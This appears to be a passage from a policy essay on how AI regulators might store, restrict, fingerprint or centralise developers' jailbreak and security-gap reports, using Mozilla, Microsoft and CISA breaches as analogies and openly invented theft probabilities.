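A regulator can leave the instructions for reproducing an attack out of its files and record only the type of flaw, its severity and whether the developer has fixed it. Someone who stole the files would then have to rediscover the attack, although the description might narrow the search. But the regulator would have to trust the developer's severity rating. F5 misjudged one of its own flaws for months, apparently in good faith, and an AI developer has a commercial reason to choose a low rating. Officials could check the rating by watching the developer reproduce the jailbreak, or by reading the full report at the developer's offices, as Illinois's auditors may have to. Both take more time and expertise than reading a document in their own office, and an official who has taken no notes will find it harder to defend a conclusion in court.

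Deleting old reports is more useful for jailbreaks than for software flaws. If Mozilla had deleted each report once the released browser contained the fix, the thief would have found 10 severe flaws instead of 53, but the one used in the known attack would still have been among them. An old jailbreak may work on a rival's model or start working again after an update, so deleting the report removes something an attacker could still use. But a regulator that deletes every report can't check whether an old fix still holds. It could instead keep a digital fingerprint of each report, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. The developer would keep the report itself, and the regulator could later use the fingerprint to confirm that the developer had handed over the original report. This works only if the developer doesn't lose or destroy its copy.

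Mozilla responded to its breach by giving fewer people access and checking their activity more closely. By the earlier leak calculation, cutting the readers of a report from 100 to 10 would raise the average wait for a leak from 73 days to two years. California's "need to know" rule also limits who can read reports about internal use. But a regulator may have only a few people who can judge a jailbreak, and if it excludes outside specialists, nobody may be left to challenge a mistaken assessment. Giving readers less detail can also slow defenders down. The companies that Microsoft restricted still receive a general description of each flaw, but not the demonstration code that could help them prepare protection quickly.

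Separate storage makes a file harder to reach from elsewhere in an organisation. Microsoft cut its bug database off from the corporate network after the 2013 breach. CISA had encrypted its files and kept the keys out of the attacker's reach, but encryption does little against someone who logs in as an authorised reader, as Mozilla's attacker did. Separate storage also slows a regulator's work, because officials can't easily search for the same flaw across several developers if each developer's reports sit in a different locked system. Finding shared flaws is one of the main reasons to collect the reports.

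Whatever the regulator stores, it needs logs as good as Mozilla's. After a breach, developers would then know which gaps to fix first, instead of having to assume that the thief had read everything.

### What a central AI register would add

Developers would keep their own files after sending copies to a register, so the register would give attackers a second place to steal them from. Suppose one company's own file has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year. If the register has the same chance, and the thefts are independent, an attacker's chance of getting the file from at least one of them is about 4%. If the register is a more attractive target and has a 10% chance of theft, the total is about 12%.

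Some attackers would accept a jailbreak for any of the ten models. The chance that at least one of the ten files is stolen is already 18% without the register, and the register raises it only to 20%, or to 26% if thieves are more likely to target it. These percentages are invented, but at any low rate of theft, a complete register adds proportionally more risk for a particular site's weaknesses than for jailbreaks in general. A single theft of the register could also expose every company's secrets at once.

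If developers fix most jailbreaks within days, a stolen list of them soon goes out of date, at least for the models it describes. A stolen list of weaknesses in data centres could stay useful for years, so there is a good case for leaving the details of weight-security gaps at the developer's site, where officials can inspect them, even if a regulator collects some jailbreaks in full.

A register limited to severity, dates and the result of an independent check would add little risk, though officials should still keep entries about unfixed gaps confidential because those entries would show attackers where to look. The American states' short incident reports are closer to this kind of register than the far more detailed documents the EU's AI Office receives. If the office keeps those documents together, a thief could learn from one break-in what would otherwise take many. That extra risk is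 worth taking only if officials use the details to verify fixes or warn other developers.
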